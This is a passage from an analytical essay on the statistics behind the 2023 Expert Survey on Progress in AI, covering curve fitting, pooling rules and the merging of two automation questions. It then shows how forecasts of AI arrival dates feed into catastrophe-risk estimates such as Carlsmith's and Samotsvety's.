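An analyst can make a curve with two adjustable numbers pass through two points. The formula then determines the curve's height at the third point, whatever the respondent answered there.

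Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 80. Only one gamma curve passes through her first two answers, with *k* at about 4.5 and θ at about 4.8 years. That curve reaches 90% after 35 years, less than half the 80 years she gave.

Every gamma curve misses at least one of her answers, and the analyst's loss function determines which. A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a curve misses, and the fitting software looks for the curve with the lowest score. If *p* is the respondent's probability at one of her three points and *q* is the height of the curve there, the two candidates are

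- squared error: the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points
- log loss: the sum of −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)] over the three points

The original analysts used squared error, and Adamczewski recommends log loss. For the hypothetical researcher, they give very different curves:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
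| Gamma curve, squared error | 10% | 50% | 99.99% |
| Gamma curve, log loss | about 18% | about 38% | about 92% |

Squared error favors the first curve because the penalty for overshooting a 90% answer is at most (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, since no curve can rise above 100%. The penalty for missing her 50% answer could be as high as 0.25. Log loss puts no such limit on the penalty for overshooting, because ln(1 − *q*) goes to minus infinity as the curve approaches 100%. It therefore produces a compromise curve, which reaches 50% after about 27 years instead of the 20 she gave.

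One survey respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Under squared error, this miss is about as bad as turning a 50% answer into 60%. It is more than 25 times as bad as that change under log loss, when each is measured by how far its score exceeds that of a perfect match.

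Most fits are much better than that. When Adamczewski ranked the fits from best to worst, the middle one was acceptable. At the 84th percentile, the odds at the respondent's 10% answer were off by a factor of 13, and beyond that the errors became enormous. In the worst fits he shows, the curve misses the 10% or the 90% answer but never the 50% answer, as we would expect from the limit on squared error.

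### Curves that match all three answers

Interpolation avoids the compromise by drawing a curve through all three points, instead of fitting a chosen formula as closely as possible. The crudest version joins the points with straight lines. Adamczewski used smooth curves of his own design, which can match any number of points exactly. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce his results.

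The generalized gamma distribution has an extra parameter, for a total of three, but as far as Adamczewski can tell it still can't match every set of three answers. He bases this on trying many cases and has no proof.

Adamczewski compared gamma, Weibull, generalized gamma and interpolated curves, and fitted the first three with both loss functions. None of these variations had a dramatic effect on the pooled curve. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why, since some of the errors in the gamma fits lean in one direction.

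Pooling averages the heights of the curves, which probably explains much of this. The 777-fold change in odds is here a change in height of only ten percentage points. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the pooled curve would be 1.5 points too high. The errors actually occur in different years, and some cancel out. Fitting by squared error also keeps the curves close to the 50% answers, which matter most for the headline date.

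This result doesn't cover everything that fitting adds to the data. All of these curves eventually rise to 100%, so comparing them can't show the effect of assuming that arrival is certain. And for the years after a respondent's last answer, an interpolated curve is based on no more data than a gamma curve.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

Once every respondent has a curve, an analyst can pool the curves vertically or horizontally. Vertical pooling combines the heights of all the curves in a given year. Horizontal pooling combines the years in which the curves reach a given height, such as 50%.

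ESPAI's original analysts pool vertically with the ordinary mean. The median is another option, and so is the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the last one, the analyst converts each probability *p*ᵢ to odds, *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is *o* / (1 + *o*). *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls this family of rules logarithmic pooling and describes it and the mean as by far the most studied.

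Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 37.3% and the median is 20%. The geometric mean of their odds (0.0204, 0.25 and 9) is 0.358, which corresponds to a probability of 26.4%.

The rules differ most when an answer becomes more extreme. The table lowers the first researcher's answer and leaves the other two alone.

| First researcher's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
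|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37.3% | 20% | 26.4% |
| 0.02% | 36.7% | 20% | 7.1% |
| 0% | 36.7% | 20% | 0% |

If one person's answer drops a hundredfold, from 2% to 0.02%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three quarters. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, provided that the person who answers 0.02% has grounds for such confidence. If people give extreme answers mainly because they are overconfident, this method gives the most influence to the worst forecasters.

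The last row shows why he couldn't use the geometric mean of odds for ESPAI. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and a single zero makes the product zero. A 100% answer has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If one respondent answers 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined. Some software returns 50% in this case, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes as a convention that doesn't follow from the rule.

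With hundreds of respondents this happens all the time, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't tell the difference. Computers also store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one. They can store a probability of one in a billion billion as a tiny positive number, but they round a probability that far below 1 to exactly 1. This gives very high probabilities undue influence compared with equally extreme low ones.

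Programmers could fix the rounding by storing the numbers differently, but that wouldn't help with respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves. In 2023, at least 15% of those who gave probabilities for HLMI put the chance within ten years at 0%.

### A floor and a ceiling

Winsorizing gets rid of the zeros and ones by raising them to a floor or lowering them to a ceiling, such as 1% and 99%. The geometric mean of odds then always has a value, but that value depends heavily on the floor. For the three researchers who answer 0%, 20% and 90%, it ranges from 6% to 39%:

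| Floor and ceiling | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 11.6% |
| 1% and 99% | 22.1% |
| 10% and 90% | 38.6% |

Nothing in the three answers favors one row over another, so Adamczewski considers the method unsuitable for a headline result. He uses it to explore the data, by finding which floor would make the geometric mean of odds agree with the ordinary mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the two agree with a floor of roughly 10% and a ceiling of roughly 90%. In the example above, the 10% floor also gives the result closest to the ordinary mean of 36.7%.

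An analyst who takes the ordinary mean treats the ESPAI data roughly as if forecasts below 10% or above 90% should not be taken literally. Adamczewski calls this quite extreme, and points out that the survey asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance reaches exactly 10% and 90%. It would be strange to ask for these probabilities and then consider them too extreme to trust.

The match can only be rough, and it must fail at both ends of the curve. With a 10% floor, every curve is at least 10% in every year, so the pooled curve would show a 10% chance of HLMI on the day after the survey. But the real mean curve doesn't reach 10% until 2027. A 90% ceiling would keep the pooled curve from ever exceeding 90%.

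### Why averaging years fails

Horizontal pooling with the mean fails because waits have a lower limit but no upper limit. A few very late dates can therefore outweigh all the others, as they did in the mean FAOL wait of 784,000 years. According to Adamczewski, a curve built from mean years would put every probability almost infinitely far in the future.

The median of the years avoids this problem. It also gives the same pooled curve as the median of the probabilities, so an analyst who takes medians doesn't have to choose between vertical and horizontal pooling. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem and asked readers for a proof.

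With an odd number of respondents and continuous, rising curves, taking the median probability in each year gives the same combined curve as taking the median year for each probability. The median probability in year *t* is at least *p* exactly when more than half of the curves have reached *p* by year *t*, which is also exactly when the median year of reaching *p* is no later than *t*. With an even number, the median is halfway between the two middle values, so the two methods can differ slightly. In a sample of 1,714, the two middle curves are usually so close that the difference isn't visible.

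The mean lacks this property. The year in which the curves' average height reaches 50% can be thousands of years away from the average of the years in which the individual curves reach 50%.

### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski had two workable rules left, the mean of the probabilities and the median. The table compares his combined estimate with the original method's results, which his code reproduces.

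| Question | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in the second row is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. Adamczewski uses the same curves, loss function and pooling rule for this row and doesn't explain the difference. It could come from small differences in code or data cleaning, which Grace and colleagues say shifted the 2022 HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. The original calculation is also hard to repeat exactly, because the older code was spread over several files that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order.

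The FAOL curve is so flat that a difference of three percentage points in height, and probably much less, is enough to move the date from 2110 to 2116. The curve rises by about half a point a year between 2051 and 2110, and far more slowly after that. The HLMI curve rises almost two points a year before its median, so small differences in the calculation would barely change the date, and both analyses give 2047.

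The combined estimate differs from the first two rows because Adamczewski both changed the pooling rule and merged the questions. We can separate the effects of these changes by merging the questions but keeping the mean. If both questions have equal weight, the merged mean curve is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. In 2051, HLMI is at about 52% and FAOL at 20%, for an average of 36%. In 2110, they are at 80% and 50%, for an average of 65%. A straight line between these averages crosses 50% in about 2080.

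| Step | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Merged with FAOL, mean | about 2037 | about 2080 | between 2110 and 2843 |
| Merged with FAOL, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the questions moves the 50% year about 33 years later. Changing the pooling rule then moves it about seven years earlier, though the real shift is probably smaller because the straight line makes 2080 a little too late. The third row also uses interpolated curves, but they hardly affect the result. Adamczewski's other results also suggest that the pooling rule matters less than merging. When he applies the median to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% years are very similar to the published 2047 and 2116.

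The pooling rule matters more at the ends of the merged curve, where it moves the 20% year about 11 years later and the 80% year at least seven years earlier, and perhaps centuries earlier.

### Why the mean reaches 80% so late

The FAOL date of 2843 comes from a split among respondents. Adamczewski plots the heights of the individual FAOL curves in 2080 and 2100 and finds one large cluster near 0%, another near 100%, and few people in between.

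Suppose that ten respondents split in this way, and that by 2110 seven of their curves are at 95% while the other three are still at zero. The mean is then 66.5%, and even if the seven rise to 100%, it can't go above 70% until the other three start to rise. If those three stay near zero until 2800, the mean can't reach 80% before then. The median, by contrast, passes 80% as soon as more than half of the curves have done so, and in this example it is already at 95% in 2110.

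The same thing happens with the real FAOL answers. By 2200 the median is higher than the mean, and in 2500 most curves are close to 100% while a minority of low curves pulls the mean down. A mean below 80% in 2842 implies that the curves are on average more than 20 percentage points short of 100%. If every curve were at either 0% or 100%, more than a fifth would still be at 0%.

The later parts of the lowest curves are mostly extrapolation, though. An 80% year of 2843 is best read as a sign that a substantial minority didn't expect FAOL in the foreseeable future, and the exact year has little meaning.

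A different minority affects the early dates. In 2040 and 2060, most FAOL curves are very low, but a few are high and pull the mean well above the median. When the mean reaches 20% in 2051, the typical respondent's own probability is lower. Adamczewski finds the same pattern for HLMI and the four occupations he examined. In every case, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median curve is steeper.

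Using the median instead of the mean makes the experts appear more certain. With the mean, the 20% and 80% points are 79 years apart for HLMI and 792 years apart for FAOL. In the combined estimate, which uses the median, they are 55 years apart. Merging two groups with such different dates should widen the gap, but the median narrows it by more.

### Choosing between the mean and the median

An announcement on the organization's blog, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, describes the changes as improvements. Adamczewski himself is more cautious, and rates his confidence in each change separately:

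| Change | Impact | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of responses | High, on how readers understand the results | Very high |
| Merging HLMI and FAOL | High, on how readers understand the results | Moderate |
| Pooling with the median | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Interpolated curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

He considers the mean a reasonable option and chose the median only because it gives the same result in both directions. That makes the median convenient but doesn't show that it is closer to the truth.

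The mean has a clearer meaning as a probability than the median does. If someone trusts all respondents equally and adopts the forecast of one picked at random, the mean is the overall chance this gives her. Suppose 60% of experts are certain that HLMI will exist by 2100 and 40% are certain that it won't. The mean is 60%, but the median is 100%, which would be a strange belief given that 40% of experts disagree.

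The median is better for describing the typical respondent. If 15% of experts are certain of HLMI by 2030 and the rest give it no chance, the mean is 15%, a probability that none of them gave. The median is 0%, which matches the answer of the other 85%.

The best pooling rule depends on how much evidence the experts share, so research on pooling doesn't settle which rule to use. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts who each see a coin land heads and then put the probability of heads at 2/3. Their average of 2/3 is correct if both saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, their combined evidence is two heads, and the correct answer rises to 3/4. When experts have different evidence, forecasters often "extremize" the average by pushing it away from 50%. In one common method, they multiply the logarithm of the pooled odds by a number greater than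 1.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a rule very similar to the geometric mean of odds, pushing the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt on any non-trivial problem. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an earlier finding by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do as well as fancier methods or better. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so their evidence probably overlaps a lot, which favors plain averaging.

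Extremizing changes the other dates but not the headline date. A pooled probability of 50% stays at 50% because the logarithm of even odds is zero, which stays zero whatever the multiplier. If an analyst doubled the logarithm of the odds on the 2023 HLMI curve, the 20% year would move from 2031 to about 2038, when the original curve reached 33%. The 80% year would move from 2110 to about 2082, when the original curve reached 67%. Extremizing thus makes the pooled forecast more confident, much as taking the median does.

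Readers often miss which rule the analysts used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls 2047 the survey's "median estimate", although the year comes from a curve of mean probabilities. This error is harmless here because the median rule gives nearly the same HLMI year. For FAOL's 80% year, the same error would attribute a date in the 29th century to the middle respondent.

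### How far apart the experts are

Both rules reduce hundreds of opinions to one curve, and the change in which Adamczewski has the most confidence is to show what this hides. Earlier plots included a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves. He shades the region that contains the middle half of them:

| By | Pooled estimate | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 20% | 1% to 60% |
| 2103 | 80% | 25% to 100% |

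A quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for it would get opposite answers from the two groups. Adamczewski would have preferred to shade a region containing more of the curves, but a region containing 95% of them would cover almost the entire plot, and even one containing 70% covered too much to be informative.

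The spread partly reflects differences in the questions. Respondents in the merged sample differed in whether they named years or probabilities and whether they thought about tasks or occupations, and each difference affects the answers. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of saying that the experts disagree.

The 100% in the last row also needs to be interpreted with care. Some respondents typed 100%, but the form didn't ask those who named years about any probability above 90%, so their curves can reach 100% only by extrapolation.

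For these reasons, he recommends quoting two points instead of the 50% year. In his concise version, experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to become feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. For readers who need something simpler, he suggests saying that it is most likely to become feasible between those two years. Both versions show that the forecast is uncertain, but they leave out the disagreement. The two dates also depend more on the pooling rule than the 50% year does. With the original method and HLMI alone, they would be 2031 and 2110.

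### Objections to merging the two questions

The argument for merging is mainly about communication. If a survey produces two dates for what looks like the same event, people will quote whichever suits them, and in practice they quote the one for HLMI. Adamczewski also argues that the definitions are so similar that respondents should, in principle, give the same forecast for both. The two questions would then measure the same opinion in two ways, and it would be natural to average the answers.

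But the two questions might not measure the same thing. Grace and colleagues say the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. They also think some respondents may have taken FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, even though the question tells them to ignore adoption. If so, the merged estimate of 2073 doesn't forecast either event, because it averages the date of an invention with the date of its spread through the economy.

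Adamczewski replies that the original authors were already merging different questions. They pooled answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, although the second group's HLMI date was twice as far away. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should report those separately too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the cases aren't quite alike. Both forms of the HLMI question use the same definition and assume undisturbed science, so any difference between their answers comes from how the question was asked. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and only one of them includes that assumption.

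Another problem is that the merged 50% year depends on how the two questions are weighted, and could be anywhere between 2047 and 2110. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until both counted equally. Equal weights are reasonable if neither question is better, but we can't tell from the survey whether that is true. If an analyst used the mean and counted every respondent once, HLMI would have 69% of the weight, and the merged year would be about 2067 instead of about 2080. Someone who thinks the occupation questions made people consider the difficulties more carefully could just as well give FAOL more weight and get a later date.

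AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but the 2024 survey results still gave two separate dates, which Portfolio reported as 2042 and 2098. There is therefore no merged date to compare with the previous year's 2073. Anyone who compares 2073 with 2042 will see a drop of 31 years in a little over a year, although the HLMI date fell by five years.

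## How arrival dates enter a catastrophe estimate

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, an analyst has to combine forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive with judgments about how dangerous it would be if it arrived in a given year. A forecast that machines will be able to do all human work by 2047 or 2073 provides only the first of these. Any cap on the arrival dates, or any assumption that arrival is certain, therefore affects the catastrophe estimate too.

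### Arrival, risk and the lag between them

Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that advanced AI arrives in year *t*, which is how much the CDF rises in that year. Let *r*(*t*) be the probability that it eventually causes a catastrophe if it arrives in that year. The probability of a catastrophe from systems that arrive by year *T* is

*P*(*T*) = sum of *f*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) over all years *t* up to *T*.

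Timeline surveys provide probabilities for when AI will arrive. They rarely provide the probability of catastrophe for each arrival date, because they usually collect one risk figure that covers every possible date.

This formula uses the date of arrival, so a catastrophe in 2060 caused by systems that arrived in 2040 counts under 2040. The lag between arrival and harm could be long. Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives the median answers as a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

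The probability that a catastrophe has happened by year *T* requires a third factor in each term, the chance that the harm comes within *T* − *t* years of arrival if it comes at all. People call both results "the risk by 2100", but the one with this factor is lower whenever the harm lags arrival.

### Four arrival periods

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP dates for AGI divide an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 into four periods, each with a 20% chance. The risks in the next table are invented, and they are lower the later AGI arrives.

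| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2066 to 2100 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Later or never | 20% | not needed | none |
| **Total** | | | **8.8%** |

The first period contributes nearly half of the total. If every catastrophe came exactly twenty years after arrival, the chance of one by 2100 would be about 8.3%, because any catastrophe from systems that arrived after 2080 would come after 2100.

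If the analyst clamps the dates at 2100, the leftover 20% moves into the last period, which then has a 40% chance of arrival and contributes 1.6%. The total rises to 9.6%. If the analyst truncates instead, each period's chance of arrival becomes 25%, and the total rises to 11%.

In general, with *F*(*T*) for the chance of arrival by the cap,

- clamped total = *P*(*T*) + [1 − *F*(*T*)] × *r*(*T*)
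- truncated total = *P*(*T*) / *F*(*T*)

Truncation multiplies the total by 1/*F*(*T*), here 1/0.8 = 1.25, whatever the risks are. The effect of clamping depends on the risk assigned to the last period. The following table uses three sets of risks with the same total of 8.8%.

| Risk in the four periods | No adjustment | Clamped | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 12%, 8%, 4% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 11% |
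| 11% in each | 8.8% | 11% | 11% |
| 4%, 8%, 12%, 20% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 11% |

Truncation in effect assigns the missing 20% the average risk of the other arrivals, which is 11% in every row, while clamping assigns it the risk of the latest arrivals. So clamping inflates the total less than truncation does if late arrivals are safer than average, and more if they are more dangerous.

The 11% is the probability of a catastrophe if AI arrives by 2100, so it is an error to report it as the overall chance. An earlier cap makes that error larger. Systems that arrive by 2065 contribute 8% to the overall chance, but truncating at 2065 divides this by *F*(*T*), which is 60%, and gives 13.3%.

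To estimate the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, the analyst also has to divide the leftover 20% between late arrival and "never". If half of that 20% is late arrival with a 4% risk of catastrophe, the total is 9.2%. The other half adds nothing, since systems that never exist can't cause a catastrophe.

### Whether earlier arrival is more dangerous

The usual reason to expect *r*(*t*) to fall over time is that people would have longer to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument for delaying superintelligence in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). More time helps most with problems that research can solve, such as alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

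McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Progress would slow after researchers solved the easier problems, but more researchers would be working on the rest, and they could experiment on models closer to the final ones. He assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so that the risk would fall in a straight line and reach zero in 2072. He called both numbers very uncertain and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

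Two other sets of estimates from 2022 fall more slowly in later decades. Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), gave his own estimate of the risk for each arrival period in *Forecasting thread*. Kokotajlo then turned the thread's question into a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), whose forecasts are in the second column.

| Arrival | Lifland | Metaculus | McAleese's line |
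|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 50% | 47% to 43% |
| 2030s | 55% | 28% | 42% to 33% |
| 2040s and 2050s | 50% | 16% | 32% to 13% |
| 2060 onwards | 45% | 15% | 12%, falling to 0% |

All three rate earlier arrival as more dangerous, but by different amounts, which matters for the caps. The next table combines each column with the LEAP arrival periods, assuming arrival is spread evenly within each period. The forecasts concern somewhat different events, so the totals only illustrate the method.

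| Risk taken from | No adjustment | Clamped at 2100 | Truncated at 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's line | 16.2% | 16.2% | 20.3% |
| Metaculus | 16.2% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Lifland | 39.9% | 48.9% | 49.9% |

The first two rows start from the same total. Clamping adds three points to Metaculus's total but nothing to McAleese's, because the risk on his line is zero in 2100.

There are also reasons to doubt that an early date is worse. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. Takeoff is the rise from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. An early start might make coordination easier. It would also leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of cheap computing power that could make progress very sudden once the right method was found.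 McAleese also worries about this stock because cheap hardware would let many small groups build dangerous systems, including groups that can't afford a safety team.

Delay could also make cooperation harder. Lifland thought longer timelines would help technical research, but he was unsure whether they would help governments and companies coordinate. A delay might give people more early accidents to learn from, but the leading developers might by then be people who don't care about safety. A war during the delay could also make cooperation harder.

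Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also assumes that the risk at launch falls as safety work advances, and asks how long people alive today should want to wait. In his model, very slow safety progress favors an earlier launch, because waiting barely lowers the risk while people keep dying of other causes. He warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

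Some of this disagreement is about speed, which an arrival date doesn't measure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a rapid rise in abilities leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them. Such a rise could happen in 2030 or 2080. Altman's preferred combination requires a slow takeoff as well as an early date. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he was concerned no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Anyone who now expects early arrival and a fast takeoff can't use the 2023 argument to lower *r*(*t*) for early years.

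The risk given that AI arrives late is also different from the effect of delaying AI. AI might arrive late because it is hard to build, or because governments banned it after a terrible accident and someone later broke the ban. These worlds differ in more than the arrival date. The formula uses the average risk across all worlds in which AI arrives in year *t*, but someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know what the pause itself would change.

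A pause also leaves more time for other catastrophes to happen. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese finds that asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other continuing dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. But he puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These dangers belong in an estimate of total risk but not in *r*(*t*), which covers only catastrophes caused by AI.

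### When the dates stop mattering

If the risk of catastrophe is the same whenever AI arrives, the chance of an eventual catastrophe is that risk multiplied by the probability that AI ever arrives. If AI is also certain to arrive, that chance equals the risk, and the arrival dates do not affect it.

ESPAI's pooled 2023 curves for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both assume that arrival is eventually certain. Linear interpolation between the published points gives about a 75% chance of HLMI by 2100 and about a 45% chance of FAOL. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% whatever the arrival year, arrivals by 2100 contribute about 7.5 percentage points of risk under the HLMI curve and about 4.5 under the FAOL curve.

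| Curve | 50% year | Catastrophe from systems arriving by 2100 | Catastrophe from systems arriving at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2047 | 7.5% | 10% |
| FAOL | 2110 | 4.5% | 10% |

The difference between 7.5% and 4.5% matters to a reader who wants to know whether her grandchildren are in danger. The 63 years between the two medians make no difference to the question of whether humanity survives the transition at all. Clamping both curves at 2100 would make both middle figures 10%, which would present the eventual risk as the risk from arrivals this century.

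Lifland's forecast is close to this case. His arrival probabilities are 1% before 2025, 8% for 2025 to 2030, 28% for the 2030s, 25% for 2040 to 2060 and 38% afterwards. They add to 100%, so he gave no probability to "never", and his total risk was about 50%. On his numbers, the total depends more on whether AI arrives at all than on when. Moving ten percentage points of probability from after 2060 to the 2030s raises it by one point, while moving the same ten points to "never" lowers it by 4.5 points.

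People who disagree about the risk this century may therefore disagree less about the risk overall. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a write-up of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, provides some evidence of this. AI skeptics and worried forecasters were closer together when they considered longer periods.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

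| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
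| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** |

The first premise corresponds to *F*(2070), and the other five together correspond to the average risk given arrival. Setting the first premise to 100% gives 7.9%. This multiplies the original estimate by 1/0.65, exactly as truncation does.

This 8% is the risk by 2070 if the technology becomes feasible by 2070. It excludes later catastrophes, because all six premises have the same deadline. For systems that first become feasible in 2068, a takeover counts only if they cause a trillion dollars of damage and then take over within two years. Carlsmith notes that his estimate would be higher with a later deadline, or if he assumed that the systems get built.

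He based the 65% mainly on his own view of AI progress, informed by work at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He also looked at the 2016 ESPAI answers, but gave them little weight because they were so inconsistent. Depending on how the question was asked, the experts' median chance by 2066 was above 30% or above 50% for HLMI, and 3% or 10% for FAOL. The next table shows what his estimate would have been if he had used those answers and kept the other five premises.

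| First premise | Probability | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL, lower answer | 3% | 0.2% |
| FAOL, higher answer | 10% | 0.8% |
| HLMI, lower answer | 30% | 2.4% |
| HLMI, higher answer | 50% | 4.0% |
| Carlsmith's own | 65% | 5.1% |
| Certain arrival | 100% | 7.9% |

The choice of survey question changes the result by a factor of about 17, although none of these questions was about catastrophe. The estimates in all four survey rows are probably too low, because the systems Carlsmith describes only have to beat people at some powerful tasks and would arrive before machines that can do everything.

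The other five premises are at least as uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival alone can't explain the increase, because raising the probability of arrival to 100% and keeping the other original values gives only 7.9%. He must also have raised at least one of the other premises, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit all six.

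### Samotsvety's 38%

In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in online competitions, estimated a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. The eleven individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. The group defined AGI roughly as AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap machines that could fully replace human labor would.

This figure is conditional on arrival, so it corresponds to Carlsmith's 8%, not his 5%. To get the chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2070, we have to multiply it by the chance of AGI by 2070. The group did not publish that number, but it gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100.

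| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Where it comes from | Unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Lowest value that fits the group's dates | 12% |
| 52% | Straight line between the two dates | 20% |
| 73% | Highest value that fits the group's dates | 28% |

Even the middle row leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. The straight line gives another 21% probability of arrival between 2070 and 2100. If the risk of catastrophe from those arrivals were 20%, they would add about four percentage points to the estimate.

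As with LEAP's two medians, multiplying the group's combined answers can mislead if the two factors are correlated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival and a 60% risk, and another gives 30% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 54% and 3%, which average 28.5%. But multiplying the average chance of arrival by the average risk gives only 21%. If the people who expect AGI soonest also consider it the most dangerous, the table's figures are lower than the average of the group's individual estimates.

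The 38% also depends on when before 2070 the forecasters expected AGI to arrive. The post *AGI x-risk timelines* makes a similar point about a survey of risk, whose respondents presumably expected AGI well over ten years away and might have given a higher risk if told it would arrive within ten. In January 2023 Samotsvety moved its forecasts earlier, to a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives about 70% by 2070, which would raise the unconditional risk from 20% to about 27% if the 38% stayed the same. But if earlier arrival is more dangerous, the 38% should have risen too.

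## What surveys of catastrophe risk show when the question changes

Carlsmith and the Samotsvety forecasters chose their own assumptions and stated them. In a large survey, the designers choose the assumptions, and respondents may not notice them. A few surveys have measured how much wording matters by giving different wordings to randomly assigned groups. Most other comparisons are between surveys that also differ in who answered and when.

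### Assuming that HLMI will exist

ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes assumes that HLMI will exist. Grace and colleagues report that 2,704 people answered it in 2023. The median probability they gave to the worst of its five outcomes, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of these respondents, 38% gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

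As with LEAP's scenarios, each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians don't have to. Among respondents who work in academia, the five medians add up to only 75%.

Let *r* be the risk if HLMI ever exists and *r*₀ the risk from lesser AI systems if it doesn't. With π again for the probability that it does, the unconditional risk is

π × *r* + (1 − π) × *r*₀.

If a researcher puts the probability of HLMI (π) at 60%, and the risk of catastrophe at 10% with HLMI (*r*) and 1% without it (*r*₀), her unconditional risk is 6.4%. She should therefore give a higher answer when told to assume HLMI than when asked about AI in general.

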